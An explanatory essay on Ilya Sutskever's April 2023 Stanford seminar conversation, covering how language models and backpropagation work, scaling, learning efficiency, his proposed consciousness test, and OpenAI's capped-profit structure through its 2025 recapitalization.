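# Ilya Sutskever at Stanford's Entrepreneurial Thought Leaders Seminar, April 2023

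## The conversation and the ideas it assumes

"Inside OpenAI" is a 50-minute online conversation between Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Ravi Belani, a lecturer at Stanford University. Stanford eCorner, the university's online library of talks on entrepreneurship, posted it on 26 April 2023. ChatGPT runs on large language models, which are large neural networks trained to predict the next word in text. Sutskever explained how these models work, why he expected progress to continue even though the easy gains from building bigger models were over, how OpenAI's unusual corporate structure paid its investors, and why the strongest models should eventually be kept closed.

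Sutskever spoke at the Entrepreneurial Thought Leaders Seminar, a weekly speaker series that is also a Stanford course. The course is worth one unit of credit and is open to all Stanford students, according to Stanford Law School's listing, *Entrepreneurial Thought Leaders' Seminar*. The public may also attend, according to The Stanford Daily's *A new student's guide to Stanford's entrepreneurial ecosystem, part 2*. The Stanford Technology Ventures Program (STVP), the entrepreneurship centre of the School of Engineering, presents the series with BASES, a student business association. In 2023 speakers usually came in person. A February session, for example, was scheduled for an auditorium on a Wednesday afternoon, with a live stream on YouTube, according to Stanford University's *Nikil Viswanathan, Alchemy @ Entrepreneurial Thought Leader Speaker Series (ETL)*. Sutskever appeared online only,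 and Belani told him to imagine the applause. Belani teaches the course and also runs Alchemist Accelerator, which funds young companies that sell to businesses, according to STVP's *Building Billion Dollar Businesses [Entire Talk]*. Several of his questions were ones an investor would ask.

The full recording runs 50 minutes and 22 seconds on the official page, STVP's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]*. Stanford cut five clips from it, totaling less than 18 minutes: *How OpenAI Measures Progress* (1:29), *The Future of Deep Learning* (3:57), *A Test for AI Consciousness* (3:48), *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (3:45) and *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (4:46). None of them includes the explanation of language models or the remarks on regulation. The captions contain errors, which sometimes differ between the clips and the full talk. For example, consciousness has "eluded" definition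 in one version and "diluted" it in the other.

Sutskever moved from Russia to Israel at five and to Canada in his teens. He earned a mathematics degree at the University of Toronto in 2005, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science there. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supervised his doctorate. One of Sutskever's projects at Toronto was a program that continued a fragment of text in the style of Wikipedia. The University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development* calls it a crude forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a neural network on ImageNet, a collection of images several orders of magnitude larger than any before it. The resulting program, AlexNet (2012), identified objects far more accurately than its competitors, and most of the field switched to neural networks. Hinton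 described their roles in A&S News' *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* (2025) by saying, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work." Google bought the three men's company, DNNresearch, in 2013, and Sutskever joined the research group Google Brain, where he worked on machine translation and on AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player at Go. He left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. Belani told the audience most of this in the introduction. Sutskever said little about his past beyond a childhood memory of looking at his own hand and a saying of Hinton's.

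OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before the talk, and it gained 100 million users in under two months, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. The next day Sutskever spoke with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, in the interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On 31 March Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT after a data breach, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The service came back on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press, two days after Stanford posted the talk.

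Alarm about AI had also reached the general public, partly because of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. An earlier poll of 20,810 people had found the same figure, but its questions might have planted the worry. The later poll removed most of those prompts. But AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Only 43% had expressed concern about human extinction in general before the poll named any cause, so naming one probably raised the count.

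### The questions and the shorter answers

Belani asked the questions in this order. The times mark where Sutskever's answers begin in the full transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023).

1. How does the technology work, in simple terms, and what about it has surprised you most? (3:47)
2. If a human learns at a rate of 1, what is ChatGPT's rate? (9:34)
3. Will machines overtake people in the pace of learning, and when? (12:15)
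4. Will consciousness come with learning, and is it a matter of degree? (13:35)
5. Why did OpenAI, which began as an open nonprofit, become a closed company with close ties to Microsoft, and did ethics enter into the decision? (18:44)
6. What of the petition to halt AI, and do you have obligations as a citizen that outweigh the technological ones? (32:17)
7. Which measures of success does OpenAI track? (35:29)
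8. Will ChatGPT be a destination, like Google, or a component inside other products? (37:16)
9. What should a Stanford student do who is interested in AI, or in AI and entrepreneurship? (38:07)
10. How will deep learning, the field of many-layered neural networks, change in the next five to ten years? (40:41)
11. Has scaling reached its limits, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said? (43:06)
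12. Is it better to train on specialist data, for law or medicine, or on everything? (44:02)
13. What did GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost to train? (46:14)
14. Will researchers and startups get more access to the models? (47:05)
15. How do you like to use ChatGPT, and how has it changed teamwork at OpenAI? (48:24)

The tenth question was the first from students and one of those with the most votes. Sutskever refused outright to discuss the cost of training. He also never said what had surprised him most, because he spent his whole first answer on the mechanism and Belani then moved on. The fifth question and its follow-ups took about fourteen minutes, more than a quarter of the session.

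Sutskever's main measure of success was technical progress, in which he included the research itself, how well OpenAI understood and controlled its systems, and how well it was carrying out its safety plan. He called the product "cool" but considered it secondary. He would not predict what shape ChatGPT would take in five to ten years, though he guessed it would be a bit of both.

Sutskever advised students to draw on their own unusual combination of talents, and in research to look for an idea that seems obvious to them but that everyone else is missing. He repeated Hinton's argument that you should trust your intuition because it will take you far if it is good, and nothing would have helped if it is bad. He thought founders should draw even more on their particular life experience.

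Sutskever liked ChatGPT best for its poems. At work, he said, it had made everyone "a little bit more productive" but hadn't dramatically changed how teams functioned. That was a fair description of early 2023, and it dates the conversation more than almost anything else in it. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

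### How Sutskever explained language models

Sutskever started from the brain, the best example of intelligence we have, which consists of a very large number of neurons. In the 1940s researchers made what he called a bold conjecture, that an artificial neuron is similar to a biological one "if you squint". An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and 0.1 goes on to the neurons in the next layer. A biological neuron is a living cell that fires electrical pulses and responds to many chemical signals, and the artificial version leaves out most of that. For Sutskever, being able to study artificial neurons mathematically and run them on a computer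 makes up for this.

A network with random weights does nothing useful. It learns by backpropagation, which Sutskever described as an equation for adapting the network's connections to experience. Strictly, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and a second, simple rule then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A chain of two connections shows the procedure. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but the right answer is 5. If we measure the error as the square of the difference, it is 1, and by calculus its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. We can then work backwards to the weights. The output changes by 2 for each unit of change in the second weight, so the slope of the error for that weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The output changes by 3 for each unit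 of change in the first weight, so the slope for that weight is 2 × 3 = 6. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from its weight changes the weights to 1.94 and 2.96, which lowers the output to about 5.74 and the error to about 0.55. Training a real network means repeating this for billions of weights over a huge number of examples. Because the calculation runs from the output back towards the input and reuses its intermediate results, one backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights. Without this shortcut, large networks would take far too much computation to train.

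The equation doesn't guarantee that a network trained this way will become good at anything. Sutskever said that much of the later progress consisted of finding out how capable the procedure is and under which conditions it works well, and he compared this to experimental biology.

For a language model, the examples come from text. The network receives a sequence of text and predicts the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. It produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If only three tokens were possible and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

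Sutskever spoke of the "prediction error" without defining it. The usual definition is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually came next:

error = −ln(p)

When a model predicts the last word of "She put the kettle on and made a pot of tea", its error is 0.11 if it gave "tea" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. A probability of 1 would make the error zero, and the error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.01 once, the single miss accounts for more than four fifths of its total error.

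Surprising words also change the model's weights much more than words it already expected. The slope of this error with respect to the correct word's score is p − 1, and with respect to any other word's score it is that word's own probability. Training therefore pushes up the score of "tea" with a strength of 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. Backpropagation carries these pushes back through the network to adjust the weights.

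Developers still rely on a model's average error over a long stretch of text that they have kept out of training. Raising e to the power of that average gives the perplexity. An average error of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely words. In 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

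A trained model writes by picking a word according to the probabilities it has calculated, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. Sutskever said the model cannot predict the next word with certainty but can narrow down the possibilities. He thought a model that does this very accurately must in some sense understand the text, though that claim needs a separate argument.

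Sutskever's answer, which was meant to be simple, left out a stage of ChatGPT's training. A network that only predicts text may well answer a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits that stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and notes that the raw model's prediction error does not depend on it. OpenAI had used such a stage for ChatGPT from the start, but a listener could come away from Sutskever's answer thinking that next-word prediction alone had produced the polite assistant.

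Sutskever ended the explanation by arguing that if artificial neurons are not very different from biological ones, then a large network that guesses the next word really well may not be very different from a person speaking. The analogy supports this conclusion less than he suggested, because people wrote the training text, and any machine that predicted it well enough would sound like a person, whatever its parts were like. The analogy is more useful as a reason to build the machine before there is any evidence that it will work. Sutskever used it that way in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, where he argued that people recognise things very quickly although their neurons are slow, which leaves time for only a few steps in sequence, so a large artificial network of moderate depth should be able to do the same. AlexNet confirmed this for images. That did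 not mean the two kinds of network learn in the same way, and when Belani took the comparison literally and asked for a ratio between them, Sutskever declined to give one.

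## What the models could learn and what scaling would add

### Prediction as a measure of understanding

In the transcript from Stanford eCorner, Sutskever said it was hard to explain clearly what it would mean for a neural network to understand something, but easy to measure and reduce the error in its next-word predictions. So OpenAI worked on prediction and expected understanding to come with it.

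He had given a fuller argument a month earlier, in his conversation with Jensen Huang. He described the last page of a detective novel, where the detective has gathered the characters and is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word, he argued, a network must have followed the plot and weighed the clues. The argument is persuasive for that one word, but training minimizes the average error over all the words. In a novel of 80,000 words, raising the probability of the culprit's name from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average error by less than 0.00003. A network can therefore score very well by learning grammar, style and stock phrases, without working out who the culprit is. Once it has mastered those, however, the small reductions in error that remain may require a lot of reasoning.

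Some researchers have looked inside trained networks for something that could be called understanding. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They told it nothing about the board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. They could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it had built an internal model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

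Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a different result with planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. If the network had learned Newton's law, its answers should have fitted a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Instead, the formula that fitted best was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. They also went back to Othello and found that when a network reconstructed the board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one, so the network had kept the information it needed to predict moves but had lost some other details of the board.

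Low prediction error is therefore a good target for engineers but a poor test of whether a network has learned the principle behind its data. OpenAI still relies on it heavily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. On OpenAI's test set, the average error was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If those figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from 0.40 to 0.47. That fits the idea that the last reductions matter most, though the later model had probably also had far more reinforcement learning.

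### Learning efficiency

When Belani asked for the ratio of ChatGPT's rate of learning to a human's, Sutskever said the two were hard to compare because people learn more from much less data. A person can learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, while a network needs a very large number of mathematics books. Belani then asked whether the machine, given unlimited data, was at a tenth of a human. Removing the limit on data didn't make the question easier, because learning efficiency is mostly a matter of how much data a learner needs. Sutskever replied that any figure would mislead, because the models were far ahead of people in breadth but behind them in depth. ChatGPT could write poetry and talk about almost any topic, but a person can understand one subject deeply after reading fairly few documents.

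GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 therefore trained on more than 2,000 times as many words. This ratio isn't the number Belani asked for, because the child also learns by looking and touching, and GPT-3 ended up knowing many more facts.

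Sutskever expected machines to become faster learners than people. He thought this would require further advances, which might take "some number of years" or a disappointingly long time. He also said that networks begin to learn faster as they improve. For instance, GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. But this kind of learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends.

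By November 2025 he was more worried about the gap. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. In 2023 he had said that huge training sets compensated for slow learning, but he now doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform the models.

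One explanation for the gap is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. The argument is plausible but incomplete, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity. Sutskever also said that biological neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make matching them harder. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, between 2030 and 2045.

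Safe Superintelligence (SSI) aims to build such a system. Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. He would not describe the method to Patel, but said the goal was something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would know little at first but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

By late July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia, which had just invested after seeing some of the secret research, said that SSI had reached significant milestones. Nvidia was also supplying SSI's chips, so its assessment was hardly independent. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's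 claim that a first model would appear within days, along with rumours that it could update its own weights while reading. No public release appears to have followed by early December. The forecasting company FutureSearch had estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026.

### The consciousness experiment

Belani asked whether consciousness would arrive along with learning. Sutskever said that it was hard to define and hard to test for, since a system might act exactly as a conscious one would and still not be conscious. He then proposed an experiment for a future AI that learns quickly from little data:

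1. Assemble some years' worth of training material about ordinary things, such as a ball, a castle or a toy, and remove every mention of consciousness.
2. Let the AI learn from this material and perhaps from many teachers, who speak of their experience only in the most superficial terms.
3. Tell the AI that there is something called consciousness, which people don't understand well and disagree about, and describe it as they do.
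4. See whether it recognises the description and says that it has been feeling the same thing but "didn't know how to articulate it".

The first two steps are meant to rule out imitation. Today's models were trained on many descriptions of inner life, so they could produce a moving account of an inner life whether or not they had one. Sutskever said he would find a positive result convincing if the AI talked about the subject eloquently and correctly.

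Even then, the AI might simply have learned in the third step how people describe consciousness and applied the description to itself. One could check for this by describing, just as vividly, an inner state that nobody has. If the AI claimed to have that too, its claim to be conscious would not be evidence that it was. A negative result would mean even less. Sutskever thought consciousness was a matter of degree and that dogs, cats and mice probably had a reduced form of it, yet none of them could pass the test.

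Ordinary language makes the first step very difficult. Even a child's story about a ball may say that a girl saw it, wanted it and was sad when she lost it, which conveys a lot about having a mind. If the experimenters also removed "see", "want", "hurt" and "remember", the AI might lack the words to understand the question.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had proposed a similar test in 2017: keep information about consciousness from an AI, then see how readily it grasps ideas such as life after death. Nobody appears to have run Sutskever's version. The training sets of the BabyLM Challenge are small enough to filter, but models trained on so little text can't hold the conversation in the fourth step. The experiment requires the improvement in learning efficiency that Sutskever was still looking for in 2025.

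### The end of easy scaling

GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Sutskever told the students that growth had been so fast because people already had data centres and just had to decide to reallocate them to a single training run.

That can't go on for long. A training run's computing power is the company's total capacity multiplied by the share the run receives. Raising the share from 0.1% to 50% makes the run 500 times larger without any new chips. After that the share can at most double, and further growth depends on building data centres, which takes time.

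The number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, doubling about every two months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). At that pace, a 1,500-fold increase takes about eight years. Parameters and computing power are different measures, but the computation used in training grew even more than the number of parameters between the two models, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the slowdown.

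When Belani said that Sam Altman thought scaling had reached its limits, Sutskever replied that he didn't know Altman's exact words, but that Altman may have meant that "the age of easy scaling has ended". Sutskever said larger networks would still be better, but would take great effort and expense to build. Altman had gone further than this at MIT that month, saying that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

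Sutskever's version fits the research better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that prediction error is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The rule implies that each further gain takes more computing power, not that scaling stops working.

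Sutskever expected progress to stay robust anyway, through perhaps a few big improvements and many small ones throughout the technology. There is good evidence that better methods had already been helping. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, as if computing power had grown 2.8-fold each year. Like Sutskever, they still credited most of the gains in that period to more computing power.

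At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its current form because computing power was growing but there was only one internet. He hadn't mentioned this limit at Stanford. A big improvement had already come that September, when OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

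Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sped up around the time these models appeared. Better methods were only part of the reason, because developers also began to use more computing power for reinforcement learning and for running the models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not show a similar doubling of pace until late 2025. On that reading, a single large improvement reached the two companies at different times.

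Pretraining hadn't stopped producing gains either. The errors OpenAI published measure pretraining alone, since step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower them. Cotra and Denain place the start of the sevenfold acceleration in February 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from a closed lab, and the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic's models also falls. This counts against Sutskever's 2025 prediction to Patel that the approach of the time would "go some distance and then peter out". He also said companies might find a "souped-up" form of pretraining, and they may have done so.

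The contributions of computing power and method to the acceleration are harder to separate, because both lower the same curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the curve less dramatically, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research along with the computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, the easy gain that Sutskever described in 2023 can return when a company keeps building data centres while its training runs stay the same size, because it will again have capacity to reallocate.

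Sutskever is now preparing to scale up as well. SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

### General before specialist training

Belani also asked whether a model for law or medicine should train on specialist data or on everything. Sutskever answered that general training has to come first, because without it the network can't understand the questions. After that, specialist training can make a huge difference. He said people working with open models already did a fair amount of it to get the most out of weaker networks. He declined to choose between specialist data and a more capable base model, because both help.

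A general model soon outperformed a specialist one on medical exam questions. Harsha Nori, Yin Tat Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, gave GPT-4 carefully designed prompts with worked examples but no extra medical training. It correctly answered 90.2% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine. However, answering exam questions is only a small part of a doctor's work.

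Developers have since done general pretraining first and then reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, as Sutskever recommended. In 2025 he told Patel that the resulting models were like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and that another student who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies, without quite meaning to, chose training tasks that resembled the tests they wanted the models to do well on.

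WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, lends this some support. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

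## Capped profit and what replaced it

The cost of large training runs also explains why OpenAI took on investors. In the Stanford eCorner transcript, Sutskever said it would in one sense be better for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until its mission was complete. But large neural networks need an enormous amount of computing, and he noted that AI startups spend most of the money they raise renting it from cloud providers. Universities had led AI research for decades but fell behind in the mid-2010s because they couldn't afford projects of this size. A nonprofit has trouble raising that much money because its donors never get any of it back.

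Belani had said that Elon Musk gave OpenAI $100 million. The real figure was about $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). At its 2015 launch, the nonprofit said Musk would eventually donate as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The lower figure strengthens Sutskever's case. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, and Microsoft alone went on to invest more than $13 billion, as The Decoder reports.

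OpenAI clearly needed investors, then, but the cost of computing doesn't settle how much it had to promise them.

### How the caps worked

Sutskever called OpenAI a "capped profit" company and said that, as far as he knew, no other company had the same structure. He compared its equity to a bond, which is gone once it has paid out. OpenAI's obligation to its investors was finite, whereas an ordinary share gives its owner part of the profits, without limit, for as long as the company exists.

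In other respects OpenAI's equity was nothing like a bond. A bondholder is owed fixed payments on fixed dates and can go to court if they don't arrive, whereas OpenAI's investors would get nothing if the company never made a profit. Their possible gains were also much larger. When OpenAI (2019) announced the structure on 11 March 2019, in a post signed by Sutskever and his fellow founder Greg Brockman, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. For an investment of $10 million, the example that TechCrunch used at the time, it worked like this:

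1. The investor puts in $10 million and agrees to a cap of 100 times that amount.
2. The investor receives a share of the company's profits until the payments add up to $1 billion.
3. The investor's claim then ends, and any further returns on it go to the nonprofit.
4. Once every investor and employee has reached their cap, the nonprofit receives everything.

If the $1 billion arrived after ten years, the investment would have grown by about 58% a year. Even after twenty years, the rate would be about 26%.

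Sutskever explained that people who joined earlier had higher caps, because attracting them took a larger possible return, and that the caps fell as the company succeeded. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the 100x cap never applied to its investment. By 2021 Altman was saying that the cap was in single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. At that level, a new investor's return on $10 million would be capped below $100 million.

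When Belani asked about the founders, Sutskever said that Altman had no equity but the other founders did, and that their equity was capped too. Belani asked how that could work, since the founders presumably hadn't bought their shares and a hundred times zero is zero. Sutskever wasn't sure he understood the question and repeated the rule about joining early. The 2019 announcement gives a multiple only for people who invested money, so it doesn't explain the founders' cap either.

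Sutskever's most ambitious claim was that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid everyone. He thought this might happen around the time AI became capable enough to cause great economic disruption, so the profits would go to a charity when many people needed help. The structure didn't guarantee that timing. The date depended on how fast profits grew compared with the total of the caps, which would keep rising if the company kept raising money.

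The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge, according to the same forum post. At that rate, a cap would double in less than four years. OpenAI could still have paid off its investors by paying them faster than the caps grew, but its obligation would no longer have had the fixed limit that the comparison with a bond depended on.

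### Microsoft and the duty to the mission

Sutskever said that every investor, including Microsoft, had signed a document with a purple rectangle at the top. It stated that OpenAI's fiduciary duty, its legal duty to put another's interests first, was to its mission. An investor could therefore lose everything if the mission required it. He thought OpenAI was fortunate to have Microsoft as an investor because he believed Microsoft understood how serious AGI was. He contrasted Microsoft's position with that of Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind outright and could direct it. Microsoft had only invested in a company that a nonprofit controlled.

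Belani asked whether the nonprofit was a general or a limited partner. "Something like this," Sutskever replied, adding that he couldn't give the precise details. OpenAI had published them four years earlier. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and the investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake in the company, and members who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. This rule applied to Sutskever, who was both a board member and a shareholder.

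Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had first given OpenAI discounted computing, but could no longer afford to once the bills rose. Investing for a return was easier to justify. In a 2022 email about the partnership, Nadella told colleagues that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The cap on profits never applied to everything Microsoft could earn from OpenAI, because some of that income, including a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, didn't depend on profits. By March 2025, Microsoft had made $9.5 billion in sales from the partnership.

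The nonprofit's control faced a serious test in November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to remove Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, and Microsoft had no vote. But Microsoft offered Altman, Brockman and other employees jobs in a new subsidiary, and investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return and a different board, as Fortune (2023) reports. Within days Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to resign unless the board did, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He then voted to reinstate Altman. Nadella and colleagues discussed 14 possible members for the new board and vetoed at least two, though Nadella later described this as making suggestions.

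Under the purple notice, investors could be made to accept a loss, but employees were still free to leave. If most of them had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with little left in it. Sutskever, however, later put some of the blame on the board, testifying that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. A better-prepared board might therefore have held out.

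### The 2025 recapitalization

On 28 October 2025, two and a half years after the talk, OpenAI abolished the caps. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and everyone with a claim on its profits received ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and the remaining 47% went to current and former employees and other investors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

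OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it needed more capital, the same reason Sutskever had given for creating the capped-profit company. Altman said the company would probably have to go public to keep building more powerful models, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) added that the nonprofit would now have major resources before AGI arrived. The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

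A simple calculation shows what the nonprofit gave up in exchange. Suppose that OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V, and that the capped claims of investors and employees add up to C. Under the old design, the nonprofit received nothing until V exceeded C, and then everything above it:

old share = V − C

new share = 0.26V

The old design pays more when V − C is greater than 0.26V, that is, when V is greater than C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C. OpenAI has never published the total of its caps, so the table uses an assumed value of $500 billion for C.

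| Total payouts (V) | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

This simplification ignores the warrant, the dilution of the Foundation's stake when OpenAI issues new shares, and a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before. It also treats C as fixed. If the caps really were going to rise by 20% a year, C would have grown about sixfold in ten years, and OpenAI would have had to be much more profitable for the nonprofit to do better under the old design.

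The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would pay out the same total under either design, which OpenAI implicitly denies when it argues for the change. If ordinary stock attracts more capital, the company may grow larger, and 26% of a larger company could be worth more. But if the old company would have paid out twice the total of its caps, the new one must pay out about 1.9 times as much as the old one for the nonprofit to break even. For very large payouts, the factor approaches 3.8.

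So the new design is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders hoped. In 2019 they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and employees. In that case the caps would have applied, and nearly everything would have gone to a charity acting for all of humanity.

Critics made much the same point. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. In the calculation, the old design gives it more than half once V exceeds 2C, so his figure requires some confidence that OpenAI will be hugely profitable. OpenAI replied that the warrant and the 26% stake together position the Foundation to be the largest single beneficiary in the long run. Without the warrant, Microsoft's slightly larger stake would pay more. The initial valuation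 was about $500 billion, so the tenfold rise the warrant requires would make the company worth about $5 trillion. The warrant therefore pays out in the kind of future where the nonprofit gave up the most, but OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the Foundation would receive.

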